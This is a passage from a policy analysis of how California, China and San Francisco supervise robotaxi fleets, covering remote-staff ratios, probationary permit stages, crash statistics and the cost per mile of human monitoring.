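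Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a license valid in California. Remote assistants don't have to meet either requirement, although according to the law's opening findings, anyone who gives a car remote input should be in the country. Waymo says its agents never drive the cars, so its staff in the Philippines can apparently continue. Earlier versions would have required both groups to hold a California license. The Assembly Transportation Committee noted that this would have excluded Americans living in other states. Waymo's agents in Arizona and Michigan would have been among them.

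The rules on local incident technicians are the larger change. Conklin (2026) writes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law doesn't require companies to send anyone to the scene of an accident or obstruction. Under the new law, they must send a technician immediately when a car is stuck and blocking traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must be able to drive the car away or tow it.

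The Senate Transportation Committee could not find out how many technicians Waymo already uses, how fast they arrive or whether they work for Waymo or a contractor. The same staffing arithmetic applies to them, but each job takes much longer. If 100 cars needed a technician during a blackout and each took 45 minutes including the drive, 20 technicians would need almost four hours.

By July 2028 the motor vehicle department must publish guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive, taking into account the location, the traffic and whether a company has enough technicians for several incidents at once. This is more sensible than the original 10-minute limit. Opponents had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some stretches of highway run for more than 60 miles between exits, and that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes.

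A contractor that supplies technicians must also employ at least 50 of them or use tow operators that already have agreements with public agencies. The Assembly Communications and Conveyance Committee considered this threshold arbitrary, because a small towing firm nearby might reach a car sooner.

A city attorney or county counsel can sue a company for up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, not when the car stops. If each of the dispatchers' 31 calls during the blackout had led to the maximum penalty for one car, Waymo would have owed $310,000. A company that fails to dispatch technicians, or to tell cities about a fleet-wide failure, can owe up to $5,000 per violation.

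These fines don't apply to the duty to have enough remote staff, which is in a different part of the law. A company that breaks that duty risks its permit, because the motor vehicle department can't renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies. Since April 2026 the department has also been able to reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or to require a person in the car. Reducing the fleet is a good remedy for understaffing because it immediately increases the number of remote staff per vehicle.

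The union accepted the result, although it had lost the ratio, because it had gained provisions on technicians, penalties and public records. *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* (2026), from the union's Northern California branch, SEIU 1021, calls the bill "landmark legislation" and emphasizes the cities' new power to seek fines. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from San Francisco's transportation authority, the SFCTA, also describes the law as a way to hold companies accountable.

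The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would override state and local laws on automated vehicles, though the Senate Judiciary Committee called its passage speculative.

### Ratios in China

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that require at least one remote safety worker for every three fully driverless taxis. The first version of California's bill had the same ratio. In areas that the city government approves, the Chinese guidelines allow these taxis to run with remote staff instead of someone aboard.

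Companies have been aiming for far fewer people. Pony.ai said in 2025 that it was working toward one remote assistant for every 30 cars. A fleet of 3,000 would then need 100 people on duty, compared with 1,000 under the guidelines. The industry changes quickly, so the ministry or the company may have revised its ratio since.

The two figures may also describe different jobs. A remote safety officer who has to watch three cars and intervene does similar work to people in the Coventry experiment, while an assistant who answers requests from 30 cars works more like a Waymo agent. A company could employ both and might count only one of them in its published ratio. Unless both companies also say what their staff do, comparing Waymo's 1:43 with a Chinese figure tells readers little about which fleet is better supervised.

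### Counting people or timing answers

Lawmakers can require a result, such as a fast response, instead of a number of staff. California has done this for emergency calls since July 1, 2026, under a 2024 law. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) explains that companies must have a dedicated phone line for emergency officials, which a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice link so that a firefighter beside it can reach someone. If officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, it must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

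The 53-minute hold during the blackout would have broken this rule. A few people are enough to comply with it, since the line seldom rings. But a company could answer all 31 calls within 30 seconds and still leave 1,500 cars waiting for advice. The operator must be able to immobilize the car or have it moved as the official directs, but the rule sets no deadline for doing so.

A rule on response times has an advantage over a ratio of staff to cars, because the number of people it requires depends on how often the software needs help. A company whose cars seldom need help can meet the rule with few people, while one whose cars need it constantly has to hire more, reduce its fleet or improve the software. Under a ratio, a company that halves its cars' requests for help still needs as many people on duty.

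A ratio is easier to check than a response time, however, because an inspector can count the people in a control center and the cars they cover, while response times come from the company's own records. The new law will require companies to give the state quarterly records of how fast technicians arrive and how the company handled obstructions, crashes and requests from officials. Those records don't include how long cars wait for remote assistants, the figure that would show whether a company has enough assistants.

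A response-time rule that averages over a whole year can also allow serious failures during surges. In the earlier example, the fleet makes about 13 million requests a year. Suppose the law required an answer within 30 seconds for 99.9 percent of them. The company could then miss the deadline about 13,000 times a year. It would still comply if 1,500 cars waited too long in each of eight surges, bringing a city's traffic to a standstill each time.

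A legislator could avoid this by applying the limit to each city's worst hour instead of the whole year. The law could also require a drill in which a large share of a city's cars request help at once, in simulation or while parked at a depot. The company would have to show how long the last car waited. It could pass the drill by keeping reserve staff on call, by answering requests from groups of cars together or by enabling the cars to handle a dark intersection without remote help.

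A fixed ratio of staff to cars is easier to defend if a legislator wants people to watch the cars continuously, because watching takes up a person's attention even when nothing goes wrong.

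## How long a probationary period should last

Lawmakers who want extra supervision only for new fleets can end a fleet's probationary period after a set time, after a set number of miles, or once the fleet performs well enough.

Time is the easiest condition to check, and a long enough period guarantees some variety in driving conditions. A year in Minneapolis includes a winter, whereas a company could meet a million-mile requirement there between May and September. But a minimum period doesn't control how much a company drives. At Waymo's average of about 190 miles per car per day, ten cars would cover about 690,000 miles in a year and 1,000 cars would cover 69 million.

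A mileage condition sets how far the cars must drive, but a company can meet it even if they drive badly. Only a performance condition, such as a limit on injuries per mile, depends on how well the cars drive. It is also the hardest to apply, because serious crashes are so rare that a company can pass or fail by chance.

### California's permit stages

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares.

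Mishra (2026) reports that under the DMV's rules of April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Makers of light vehicles must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, a total of at least 100,000 miles before a driverless car can enter commercial service, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

The CPUC has its own four permits, which SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) describes alongside the DMV's three.

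| Agency and permit | Safety driver required? | Fares allowed? | Test miles before the next DMV permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV, testing with a driver | Yes | No | 50,000 |
| DMV, driverless testing | No | No | 50,000 |
| DMV, driverless deployment | No | Yes, with a CPUC permit | None |
| CPUC, drivered pilot | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| CPUC, driverless pilot | No | No | Not applicable |
| CPUC, drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
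| CPUC, driverless deployment | No | Yes | Not applicable |

Ten cars each driving 190 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in less than four weeks. In February 2026, Waymo's national fleet drove that distance about every two hours.

Besides setting a small mileage requirement, the DMV looks at how the cars performed. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company has to test throughout its intended operational design domain and submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that its cars are safe. It must also report its crashes, certain braking events and any cars that got stuck during the previous 12 months, but the rules don't limit how many of these events it may have. The department approves the application if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk," a term that Inside Global Tech notes the rules don't define.

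The CPUC also requires a company new to its programs to attest to 30 days of experience on California roads before it carries passengers. A company that wants to charge fares without a driver aboard needs an approved passenger safety plan as well. SFCTA complains that the commission declined to set any performance targets.

The commission's latest proposal, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), would keep all four permits and change how companies add areas or recover a suspended permit. It has no legal effect until the commissioners adopt it. On October 30, 2026, KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* described the commission as still adopting new rules.

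Few companies get past the first stage. In June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver and six had a permit to test without one, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee.

### San Francisco's five stages

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) has proposed a much longer probation with numerical limits. It developed the framework with a panel of experts and published it in September 2025. The limits on fleet size, hours and roads tighten when the safety driver leaves the car, then loosen at each later stage.

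| Stage | Miles needed to enter | Cars allowed per 250,000 residents | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None | 100 | No public passengers |
| Driverless pilot | 2 million with a safety driver | 50 | Evenings, mostly quiet areas, 25 mph, no fares |
| Commercial 1 | 1 million driverless | 100 | As in the pilot, but with fares |
| Commercial 2 | 2 million driverless | 500 | Midday and evenings, outside the urban core, 35 mph |
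| Commercial 3 | 5 million driverless | 1,000 | 65 mph |

The driverless totals are cumulative, so a company needs five million driverless miles in all to reach the last stage. In San Francisco, the pilot would allow about 170 cars.

The company must also keep its rates of crashes, stops and obstructions below the limits in the table, which are given as the average distance a fleet must drive between events to enter each stage.

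| Event | Driverless pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with only property damage | 758,000 miles | 758,000 | 758,000 | 758,000 |
| Injury | 1.3 million | 1.3 million | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Death | 75 million | 75 million | 75 million | 75 million |
| Obstruction of an emergency crew | 14,000 | 33,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Unplanned stop over 2 minutes | 200 | 600 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
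| Unplanned stop over 15 minutes | 2,000 | 5,900 | 40,000 | 77,000 |
| Car that staff or a tow truck must retrieve | 14,000 | 33,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

The crash limits are placeholders that match the 2022 national rates for human drivers, which were 132 property-damage crashes, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. SFCTA says real limits would need local figures and might use the rates of alert, attentive drivers, which would be fairer to the public.

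The limits on stops become 40 times stricter between the pilot and the final stage. Under these limits, a company would have found it very hard to pass off an event like the San Francisco blackout as a minor problem. At the strictest limit, Waymo's 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the blackout would have used up the allowance for 12.7 million miles, more than its entire national fleet drove in three weeks in early 2026.

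A weakness is that a company qualifies for the final stage with driverless miles driven only in fair weather, at no more than 35 mph, and away from freeways and the urban core. It may then drive on freeways, in the urban core and in storms. It will have tried these conditions earlier with a safety driver, but when it drives its first driverless mile on a freeway, it will already be allowed to run 1,000 cars for every 250,000 residents. A separate mileage requirement for freeways, downtown streets and bad weather would fix this.

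### How many crash-free miles are enough

Suppose a fleet injures people at an average rate of *r* per mile. If injuries happen independently, the probability of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without an injury, a regulator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

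Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation for automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. The next table applies the same method to the San Francisco limits. Its last column shows how much farther the fleet must drive if one event happens.

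| Event | Limit per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with only property damage | 132 | 2.3 million | 3.6 million |
| Injury | 75 | 4 million | 6.3 million |
| Death | 1.33 | 225 million | 357 million |

The framework's five million driverless miles are enough to show an acceptable injury rate if nobody is injured, but showing an acceptable death rate would take about 45 times as many miles. California's 50,000 miles are far too few for either. A fleet that drove that far without injuring anyone would have shown only that its injury rate was probably less than 80 times the human average.

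A pilot fleet of 170 cars, each driving 190 miles a day, would need about 19 years to cover 225 million miles. Waymo's national fleet could do it in a little over a year at its February 2026 pace, but it already had 3,000 cars by then. Only a company that has already expanded can collect enough evidence about deaths, so a city can't require that evidence before a company expands.

A test based on injuries is practical, but it takes longer than the rule of three suggests because even a very safe fleet will probably injure someone eventually. A fleet with a fifth of the average human injury rate would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one injury in four million miles, in which case it would need more miles. If the test instead covers 12 million miles and allows up to three injuries, this fleet passes about 89 percent of the time, while one no safer than the average driver passes about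 2 percent of the time. The pilot fleet of 170 cars would take about a year to drive that far.

These figures assume that the software stays the same throughout, which it won't over a year.

### When one crash decides the result

SFCTA tested its framework on a hypothetical company, Omicron, using simulated data because the real companies don't publish enough. Omicron began driverless service in October 2023 and had one property-damage crash the following month. It had driven only 309,000 driverless miles by the end of the quarter, so it failed with a rate of 324 crashes per 100 million miles, above the limit of 132.

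A fleet exactly at the limit would have a one-in-three chance of at least one such crash in 309,000 miles. A single crash in that distance is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 17 to 1,500 per 100 million miles (a 90 percent confidence interval), so a regulator could learn almost nothing from it about whether the cars are better or worse than human drivers.

Omicron's punishment was mild. It went on provisional status and had to report a falling rate every quarter until it was back under the limit. The rate fell as long as Omicron kept driving without another crash, so a company could recover this way without improving its software. Omicron was back in good standing by May 2024.

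A dangerous fleet can also meet the limits. The following table gives the chance that a fleet would be within the injury limit when it first reaches each driverless mileage. The limit allows no injuries at one million miles, at most one at two million, and at most three at five million.

| Fleet's true injury rate | After 1 million miles | After 2 million miles | After 5 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
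| Half the limit | 69 percent | 83 percent | 88 percent |
| Exactly the limit | 47 percent | 56 percent | 48 percent |
| Twice the limit | 22 percent | 20 percent | 6 percent |

A fleet that injures people twice as often as human drivers has about a one-in-five chance of passing the first test. If it fails, it can keep driving and try again later, so its chance of passing eventually is higher. (The calculation treats injuries as independent, although one crash can hurt several people.)

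SFCTA's experts answered this criticism well by distinguishing "risk management," which limits how much danger the public faces, from "proof-of-safety," which demonstrates safety with statistical rigor. The framework is mainly meant for risk management, although the data could eventually contribute to proof-of-safety.

Software that injures people ten times as often as human drivers do would injure someone about every 133,000 miles in the pilot, and its chance of completing a million miles without an injury would be less than one in a thousand. The city would find out while the company had only 170 cars, driving slowly in the evenings. A fleet the size of Waymo's running the same software would injure about 30 people a week. The stages therefore protect the public from terrible software, even if they can't distinguish a slightly bad fleet from a slightly good one.

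Probationary periods offer less protection against rare, deadly failures. A fleet that killed people ten times as often as human drivers would still have about an even chance of driving five million miles without a death. If no one died, a regulator would have to rely on there being enough injuries to reveal the problem.

It would make sense for a regulator to promote a company when the evidence shows that its rate is probably below the limit and demote it when the rate is probably above. If the evidence is unclear, the company would stay where it is and keep driving. Omicron would have stayed where it was after its first crash, and the regulator would not have had to declare a failure.

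Long stops are much easier to judge because they happen often. A fleet exactly at the final limit would make about 625 stops of more than two minutes in five million miles, and chance would usually change that number by only about 25. Long stops also delayed Omicron the most. SFCTA calculates that Omicron could have entered the last stage in October 2025 if it had reduced its stops sooner. It entered in April 2027, more than five years after its first test drive.

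Cities that mainly want robotaxis to stop blocking streets can therefore reliably tell from a fairly short probation whether they have. Judging the death rate takes much longer. In the simulation, Omicron had driven 220 million driverless miles without killing anyone by the end of 2032, but the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the limit of 1.33.

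### Miles with a monitor aboard

Both California and the San Francisco framework start with supervised miles. This is the safest way to begin, but it measures the combined performance of the car and its human monitor.

If a fleet drives four million miles with safety drivers and injures nobody, then by the rule of three, the car and driver together probably injure fewer than 75 people per 100 million miles. If the drivers prevented half of the injuries the software would have caused, the upper limit for the software alone is 150. If they prevented nine in ten, it is 750. Nobody knows how many they prevented, so the record can't be used to predict how the car would do without them.

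A regulator can learn more from a bad record with safety drivers than from a good one. SFCTA expects a car with a trained safety driver to have a better record than ordinary human drivers, and treats a worse record as a "red flag." A city can therefore use supervised miles to reject a fleet, but not to certify that it is safe without a driver.

Counting disengagements doesn't solve the problem. To enter the driverless pilot, a company must have no more than one disengagement every 200 miles, and Omicron easily qualified with about one every 1,700 miles. But a company could lower its count by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make the testing more dangerous. It is probably better to require companies to report disengagements without limiting them.

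A company can estimate how often its software would have crashed without a safety driver. It simulates what would have happened after each takeover if the driver had not intervened, then adds the simulated collisions to the real ones. Waymo did this with its early test miles.

A good safety driver can hide how often the software would crash on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has one real crash in two million supervised miles, or 50 per 100 million, which is well below the limit. Its drivers also took control 1,000 times, and simulations show that 12 of those takeovers prevented a collision. The software alone would then have had 13 crashes, or 650 per 100 million miles, almost five times the limit.

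The estimated rate depends on how the simulated people behave. If a simulated pedestrian jumps back half a second sooner, some of the 12 collisions disappear, and if only six remain, the rate falls to 350. The company runs the simulator and benefits from a low number, so a regulator should ask for results under several assumptions about how other people react. The method also can't account for a driver who made the car's mistake worse, unless the engineers separate those crashes from the rest.

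The best check on a company's predicted crash rate comes once the safety drivers leave. A regulator could require the company to publish its prediction before the driverless pilot begins. At a rate of 650 crashes per 100 million miles, the fleet should have six or seven crashes in its first million driverless miles. If the company had predicted one crash and the fleet had seven, the regulator would know not to trust the company's simulator and could require safety drivers again.

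However long a temporary requirement for in-car monitors lasts, the city will have no direct evidence of how the cars drive alone when it ends. The next step should be a small driverless fleet under other limits, since going straight to an unrestricted service would expose many people to software that nobody has tested without a monitor's help.

### When probation should start again

Even after a company finishes its probation, California's DMV requires another application and 25,000 more test miles if the company adds a geographic area, a type of road or a vehicle model. The DMV requires the same if the company changes its operating hours or raises its maximum speed by more than 15 mph.

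A company's record in other cities is some evidence of how safely its cars will drive in a new one. A car that has avoided pedestrians in Phoenix for years will presumably avoid them in Sacramento. The company still lacks experience with local hazards, such as fog, trams or an unusual junction, but a short probation on those streets can provide it. SFCTA would instead have companies go through the stages separately in each place, regardless of their record elsewhere.

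How long that would take depends heavily on the company. In a city of 500,000 people, an operator that ran as many cars as each stage allowed and drove each car 190 miles per day could complete the required miles in about five months. The restriction to evening hours would slow it down, but it would still finish far sooner than Omicron did. It could also start in April and reach the final stage before the first snow, so in places with hard winters it would be sensible to require at least one full year as well as the mileage.

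The CPUC's proposed decision would not require another 30 days of road experience when a company changes its operating area. Los Angeles's transportation department had asked for a new 30-day period for changes such as adding freeways, and according to the CPUC, SFCTA wanted one for changes that affect the passenger safety plan. Waymo replied that the period was originally meant to ensure that a company had driven in California before it carried passengers, and the proposal follows this reasoning. The cities' concern about freeways is reasonable, but the DMV's 25,000-mile requirement already covers new road types and is a better test than a number of days.

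The CPUC assessed Waymo's latest expansion by reviewing documents. It approved a request that Waymo had filed in January and supplemented in May, effective August 14 (CPUC, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) reports that the request concerned a safety plan and that the approval should cover 18 counties and a new vehicle, the Ojai minivan, as well as the existing Jaguars.

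A new vehicle should get some retesting even if its software is familiar. Its sensors may sit at a different height, with different blind spots, and it may take longer to stop. Engineers can do much of this testing on a closed course, measuring braking distances and checking what the sensors miss. If a company changes the vehicle and the city at once, a regulator should ask for separate results to tell which change caused any new problem.

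Software is the hardest case. A faulty update could make thousands of cars drive worse overnight, while expanding to a new neighborhood affects only the cars that go there. The DMV's rules require companies to provide updates at least once a year or as necessary to improve safety, but the list of changes that need a new application leaves out software releases.

Restarting the full probation after each software update would be a mistake. A fleet of 100 cars would need about seven months to drive four million miles, so a company that released updates every month would never finish probation. It would also have a reason to delay repairs. When Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, the public needed the correction as soon as possible, without waiting for millions of miles of driving.

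A staged release would be better. The company would test the new version in simulation against past failures and then install it in a small share of its cars, with monitors aboard if the change affects how the car brakes or responds to pedestrians. It would update the rest of the fleet only after comparing the updated cars with the others. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, 5 percent of the fleet would drive about 200,000 miles in a week. That is too few miles to detect a small change in the injury rate, but enough to detect a sharp rise in hard braking or long stops.

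The same problem affects a company's older record. If Waymo cites 200 million driverless miles, the current version of its software may have driven only a fraction of them. Regulators can still count the older miles, since most updates probably leave most of the driving unchanged, but they should give more weight to recent ones. The framework's cumulative rates do the opposite. If Omicron had suddenly become twice as dangerous for a month at the end of the simulation, its average over 220 million miles would hardly have changed.

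### After a serious crash

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise to run commercial service throughout San Francisco. Less than eight weeks later, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the street.

An injury limit alone would not have stopped the company. Under the San Francisco framework, a fleet with five million driverless miles can have three injuries and still move up. But this crash showed that the software could misjudge a collision and then drive with someone underneath the car, and any other car in the fleet might have done the same. How a crash happened can matter far more than its effect on the average, so SFCTA lets regulators act on the severity and circumstances of a single event. They could also take no action if another driver caused a minor crash that no reasonable person could have avoided.

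At the time, if a company broke the DMV's rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke its permit. It took away Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment, so the company could test only with a safety driver. In effect, Cruise had to start its probation again from the first stage. It has since ceased operations.

Under the April 2026 rules, the department can shrink a service or require a test driver or support person in each car again. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Officials are more likely to act quickly because they no longer have to choose between closing a whole service and leaving it alone.

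Putting a human monitor back in the car helps with some failures more than others. A monitor aboard the Cruise car would probably have known that it had hit a pedestrian and might have stopped the car before it pulled over. If the software swerves without warning, a monitor may react too late, and the department would do better to take the cars off the road.

A large company would also struggle to find enough people. Keeping a driver in each of 1,000 cars around the clock takes about 4,200 employees, and a company that has run without monitors for years won't have them. It would have to park most of its fleet while it hired and trained staff. The requirement would therefore sharply cut service at first, which may be what the department wants after a serious crash. In a car without a steering wheel, a "support person" could do little more than press a stop button, if the car has one.

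The rules set no time or mileage for ending a restriction. The company submits data on how it has corrected the problem, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. This flexibility is useful because a broken sensor and a flawed response to pedestrians need different tests. But the public can't tell in advance what evidence will be enough, and officials may come under pressure to accept a plausible explanation. When the department imposes a restriction, it could publish the test that the company must pass.

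If the DMV suspends or revokes a permit, the company automatically loses its CPUC authorization too. The CPUC acknowledges that its existing decisions don't provide a clear way to restore that authorization. Under the proposal, the company would first recover its DMV permit and then show commission staff that it had resolved the original problem. The staff could approve the return or send a difficult case to the commissioners.

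Several parties wanted stricter conditions for returning after a suspension. San Francisco's transportation agency and airport wanted staff to restore permits only for pilot programs with a driver aboard, and only if the suspension did not involve safety or misleading customers or the commission. The California Airports Council wanted any company returning to the pilot program to have a safety driver aboard, which would amount to a new probationary period. The proposal does not require this, but it would not prevent the DMV from doing so.

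That period would need its own exit test. After a crash like Cruise's, the company could drive another 25,000 miles, or even a million, without anyone ending up under a car, so those miles would show little about whether it had fixed the fault. Engineers would have to recreate the collision with a dummy on a closed course, vary the angle and speed, and show that the car stays where it is each time.

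## What supervision costs

Most of the cost of supervising robotaxis is pay, so a short formula gives a fair estimate:

cost per mile = people on duty × hours × hourly cost ÷ miles driven

Filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time workers. If each hour of work costs the company $30, the post costs about $5,000 a week, or $262,000 a year.

### Three levels of supervision for one fleet

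The table shows what three levels of supervision would cost at $30 an hour, using Waymo's February 2026 figures of 3,000 cars, four million miles and 400,000 rides a week.

| Supervision | People on duty | Full-time workers | Cost per week | Cost per mile | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's remote agents | 70 | 294 | $353,000 | $0.09 | $0.88 |
| Remote staff at 1:5 | 600 | 2,520 | $3.0 million | $0.76 | $7.56 |
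| A person in every car | 3,000 | 12,600 | $15.1 million | $3.78 | $37.80 |

At any other ratio, the cost per mile is $3.78 divided by the number of cars each person covers. At one person for every three cars, the ratio China long required, supervision would cost $1.26 a mile. According to Human Progress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, China has since loosened that requirement.

The in-car figure is an upper bound because it includes a monitor for every parked car. Paying monitors only while the cars were moving, at an average of 15 mph, would cost $2 a mile, or $20 a ride. The real cost would fall between the two figures, since monitors also need pay while they take breaks or wait for the next passenger. A company would probably run fewer cars at quiet times, because a waiting robotaxi costs almost nothing when empty but $30 an hour with a monitor aboard.

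Supervision also adds more to the cost of slow trips. KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026) describes a Waymo ride from downtown San Antonio to the airport that took 31 minutes, compared with about 15 for the usual drive, because the company doesn't use freeways there. A monitor would have added about $15.50 to the cost of the trip, which was priced at about $24, not counting the time to reach the passenger.

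### Is $30 an hour realistic?

The job site ZipRecruiter (2026) put average pay for remote Waymo jobs in the United States at $22.22 an hour in June 2026. This is weak evidence of what remote agents earn, because it is a job board's estimate and may include other kinds of work. The average also leaves out payroll taxes, benefits, training, managers and equipment. If those add about a third to wages, an hour costs the company about $30, so the assumed figure seems reasonable for American staff.

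Waymo may pay less, since about half of its agents work in the Philippines. If an hour of their time cost $10, the average across all agents would be $20, and remote assistance would cost about 6 cents a mile instead of 9.

An in-car monitor's pay could also depend on local law. FOX 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis* reports that the proposed ordinance would have entitled monitors to at least the minimum rates in the city's rideshare laws. Rates for rideshare drivers may have to cover the cost of a car, which a monitor doesn't supply. New York City's standard, for example, was $27.86 an hour for the driver and vehicle combined, according to *Regulating TNCs* (2019), a study of rideshare regulation.

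### Could fares cover it?

Obi, a company that compares ride prices, collected fares in the San Francisco Bay Area from late November 2025 to January 1, 2026. The median fare was $17.25 with Waymo, $14.94 with Uber and $12.99 with Lyft (Obi, 2026).

At those prices, Waymo's remote agents cost about 5 percent of a median fare. One agent for every five cars would cost 44 percent, and even the lower estimate for an in-car safety driver, $20 a ride, is more than the whole fare. This comparison is rough because the staffing costs are national averages and the fares come from one expensive region.

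Waymo has little room to raise its fares. Obi found that Waymo's premium over Uber and Lyft had fallen to 12–27 percent, from 30–40 percent earlier. In KSAT's San Antonio comparison, Waymo and Uber both quoted about $24, Lyft quoted $21, and a taxi would have cost $30 to $40. Most of the people KSAT asked at the airport said they would take a car with a driver if it cost the same and arrived sooner.

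*Regulating TNCs* estimated in 2019 that a driverless taxi with a safety driver would cost more than twice as much as a rideshare car. Uber passengers also pay for a driver's time, but the car costs much less than a robotaxi. Under two contracts proposed at the time, leasing an automated car or shuttle would have cost well over $100,000 a year.

Tesla was probably losing money on each Bay Area ride to attract customers, so its low prices are weak evidence that monitors are affordable. The median ride in Obi's survey cost $7.39 with a safety driver aboard. At $30 an hour, that would cover less than 15 minutes of the driver's time, including the drive to the passenger. A company can sustain such losses for a while in one region, but not indefinitely across the country.

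### What earlier studies assumed

In R Street Institute's *The true flaw of driverless cars isn’t the tech*, transport researcher Ashley Nunes says, "Driverless does not mean humanless." He has long argued that cost estimates for robotaxis leave out the people who monitor the cars.

In *Autonomous taxis & public health*, Nunes and Hernandez (2020) asked whether a driverless taxi in San Francisco could be as cheap as owning a car. According to The Drive's *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis*, they assumed $211,662 a year for remote safety oversight, or about $24 an hour for one post filled round the clock. They also included $250,000 for a taxi medallion (a city license to run a cab) and $9,600 a year for insurance. With these costs included, they estimated that a driverless taxi would cost between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile, compared with 72 cents for a private car.

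The study also assumed that driverless taxis would be used at 52 percent of capacity, the same as ordinary taxis. To match the cost of a private car, the company would have had to raise that to 100 percent and also cut its profit from 27 to 17 cents a mile. No taxi company can keep every car occupied all the time, so by the study's estimates driverless taxis couldn't match that cost with one paying party per trip.

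*Estimating the energy impact of electric, autonomous taxis* (Nunes, Huh and colleagues, 2021) shows more clearly how much of the fare depends on supervision. It puts the fare at $2.24 a mile with immature technology and $1.42 with mature technology. All other inputs contribute the same amount in both cases, so the 82-cent difference comes from needing less supervision. The fares are consistent with supervision costing about 90 cents a mile when one person covers five cars and 9 cents when one person covers 50. These figures are close to the 76 cents and 9 cents calculated above for ratios of 1:5 and 1:43.

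Several of these assumptions have aged badly:

- Waymo runs in San Francisco under state permits, so it doesn't need a $250,000 medallion for each car.
- Nunes and Hernandez priced the car at $15,000, which they admitted was "unrealistically low."
- They found that costs per car stopped falling at around 10 taxis, while Waymo spreads 70 agents over thousands.

The errors partly offset each other. Cheaper licensing and supervision lower the cost, but Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) describes high fixed costs for vehicles and digital infrastructure. Nunes and colleagues' comparison with ordinary taxis, which cost $3.55 a mile, is probably more useful for a city than their comparison with private cars. On their figures, a robotaxi is cheaper than a taxi if one person oversees several cars. Adding $2 to $3.78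 a mile for an in-car monitor would remove most or all of that advantage.

Remote driving saves less money than remote assistance because someone has to be at the controls for the whole trip. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated Dutch trucks driven from a control center. A remote driver can switch to another truck while one is loading, so the fleet needed at most 0.6 drivers per truck to avoid delays, or 0.4 if it accepted small ones. That would cut labor costs by 40 to 60 percent. At 0.6 drivers per car, Waymo's fleet would need 1,800 remote drivers on duty, costing about $2.27 a mile.

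### The cost of preventing one injury

To judge whether supervision is worth its price, a city needs to know what it gets for the money. For injuries, the sum is:

cost per injury prevented = cost per mile ÷ (injuries per mile without supervision × share prevented)

Suppose an unsupervised fleet would injure people at the national rate for human drivers, about 75 per 100 million miles, and supervision prevented every injury. One remote worker for every five cars would cost about $76 million per 100 million miles, or $1 million per injury prevented. A person in every car would cost $378 million, or $5 million per injury prevented.

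Those are the most favorable figures possible for a fleet with that injury rate. If the cars are safer, monitors have fewer injuries to prevent, and a monitor who misses some errors prevents only some of those injuries. The next table uses 15 injuries per 100 million miles for a safer fleet. This is an 80 percent reduction from the human rate, close to the reduction in injury crashes that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found for Waymo.

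| Injuries per 100 million miles | Share prevented | Cost per injury prevented, 1:5 | Cost per injury prevented, person in every car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | All | $1 million | $5 million |
| 75 | Half | $2 million | $10 million |
| 15 | All | $5 million | $25 million |
| 15 | One in three | $15 million | $76 million |
| 15 | One in six | $30 million | $151 million |

The one-in-three share comes from Waymo's early test cars, which had 14 crashes in 2.1 million miles. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* (Freedman, Kim and Muennig, 2018) reports that the company's simulations predicted seven more crashes if the test drivers hadn't taken over. By this estimate, the drivers prevented seven of 21 crashes, including all those the cars would have caused. But the sample is tiny, the simulations were Waymo's own, and most of the real crashes were minor.

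One in six is probably more accurate for Waymo's current service, because its cars were, or may have been, the main cause of only 10 of the 64 crashes in the insurance institute's study.

Both columns assume the same share of injuries is prevented, which makes remote staff look more effective than they are, because they can almost never stop a sudden collision. In-car monitors cost five times as much as remote staff who each supervise five cars, so they are better value if they prevent more than five times as many injuries. They may well do so, though both would still be expensive ways to prevent injuries.

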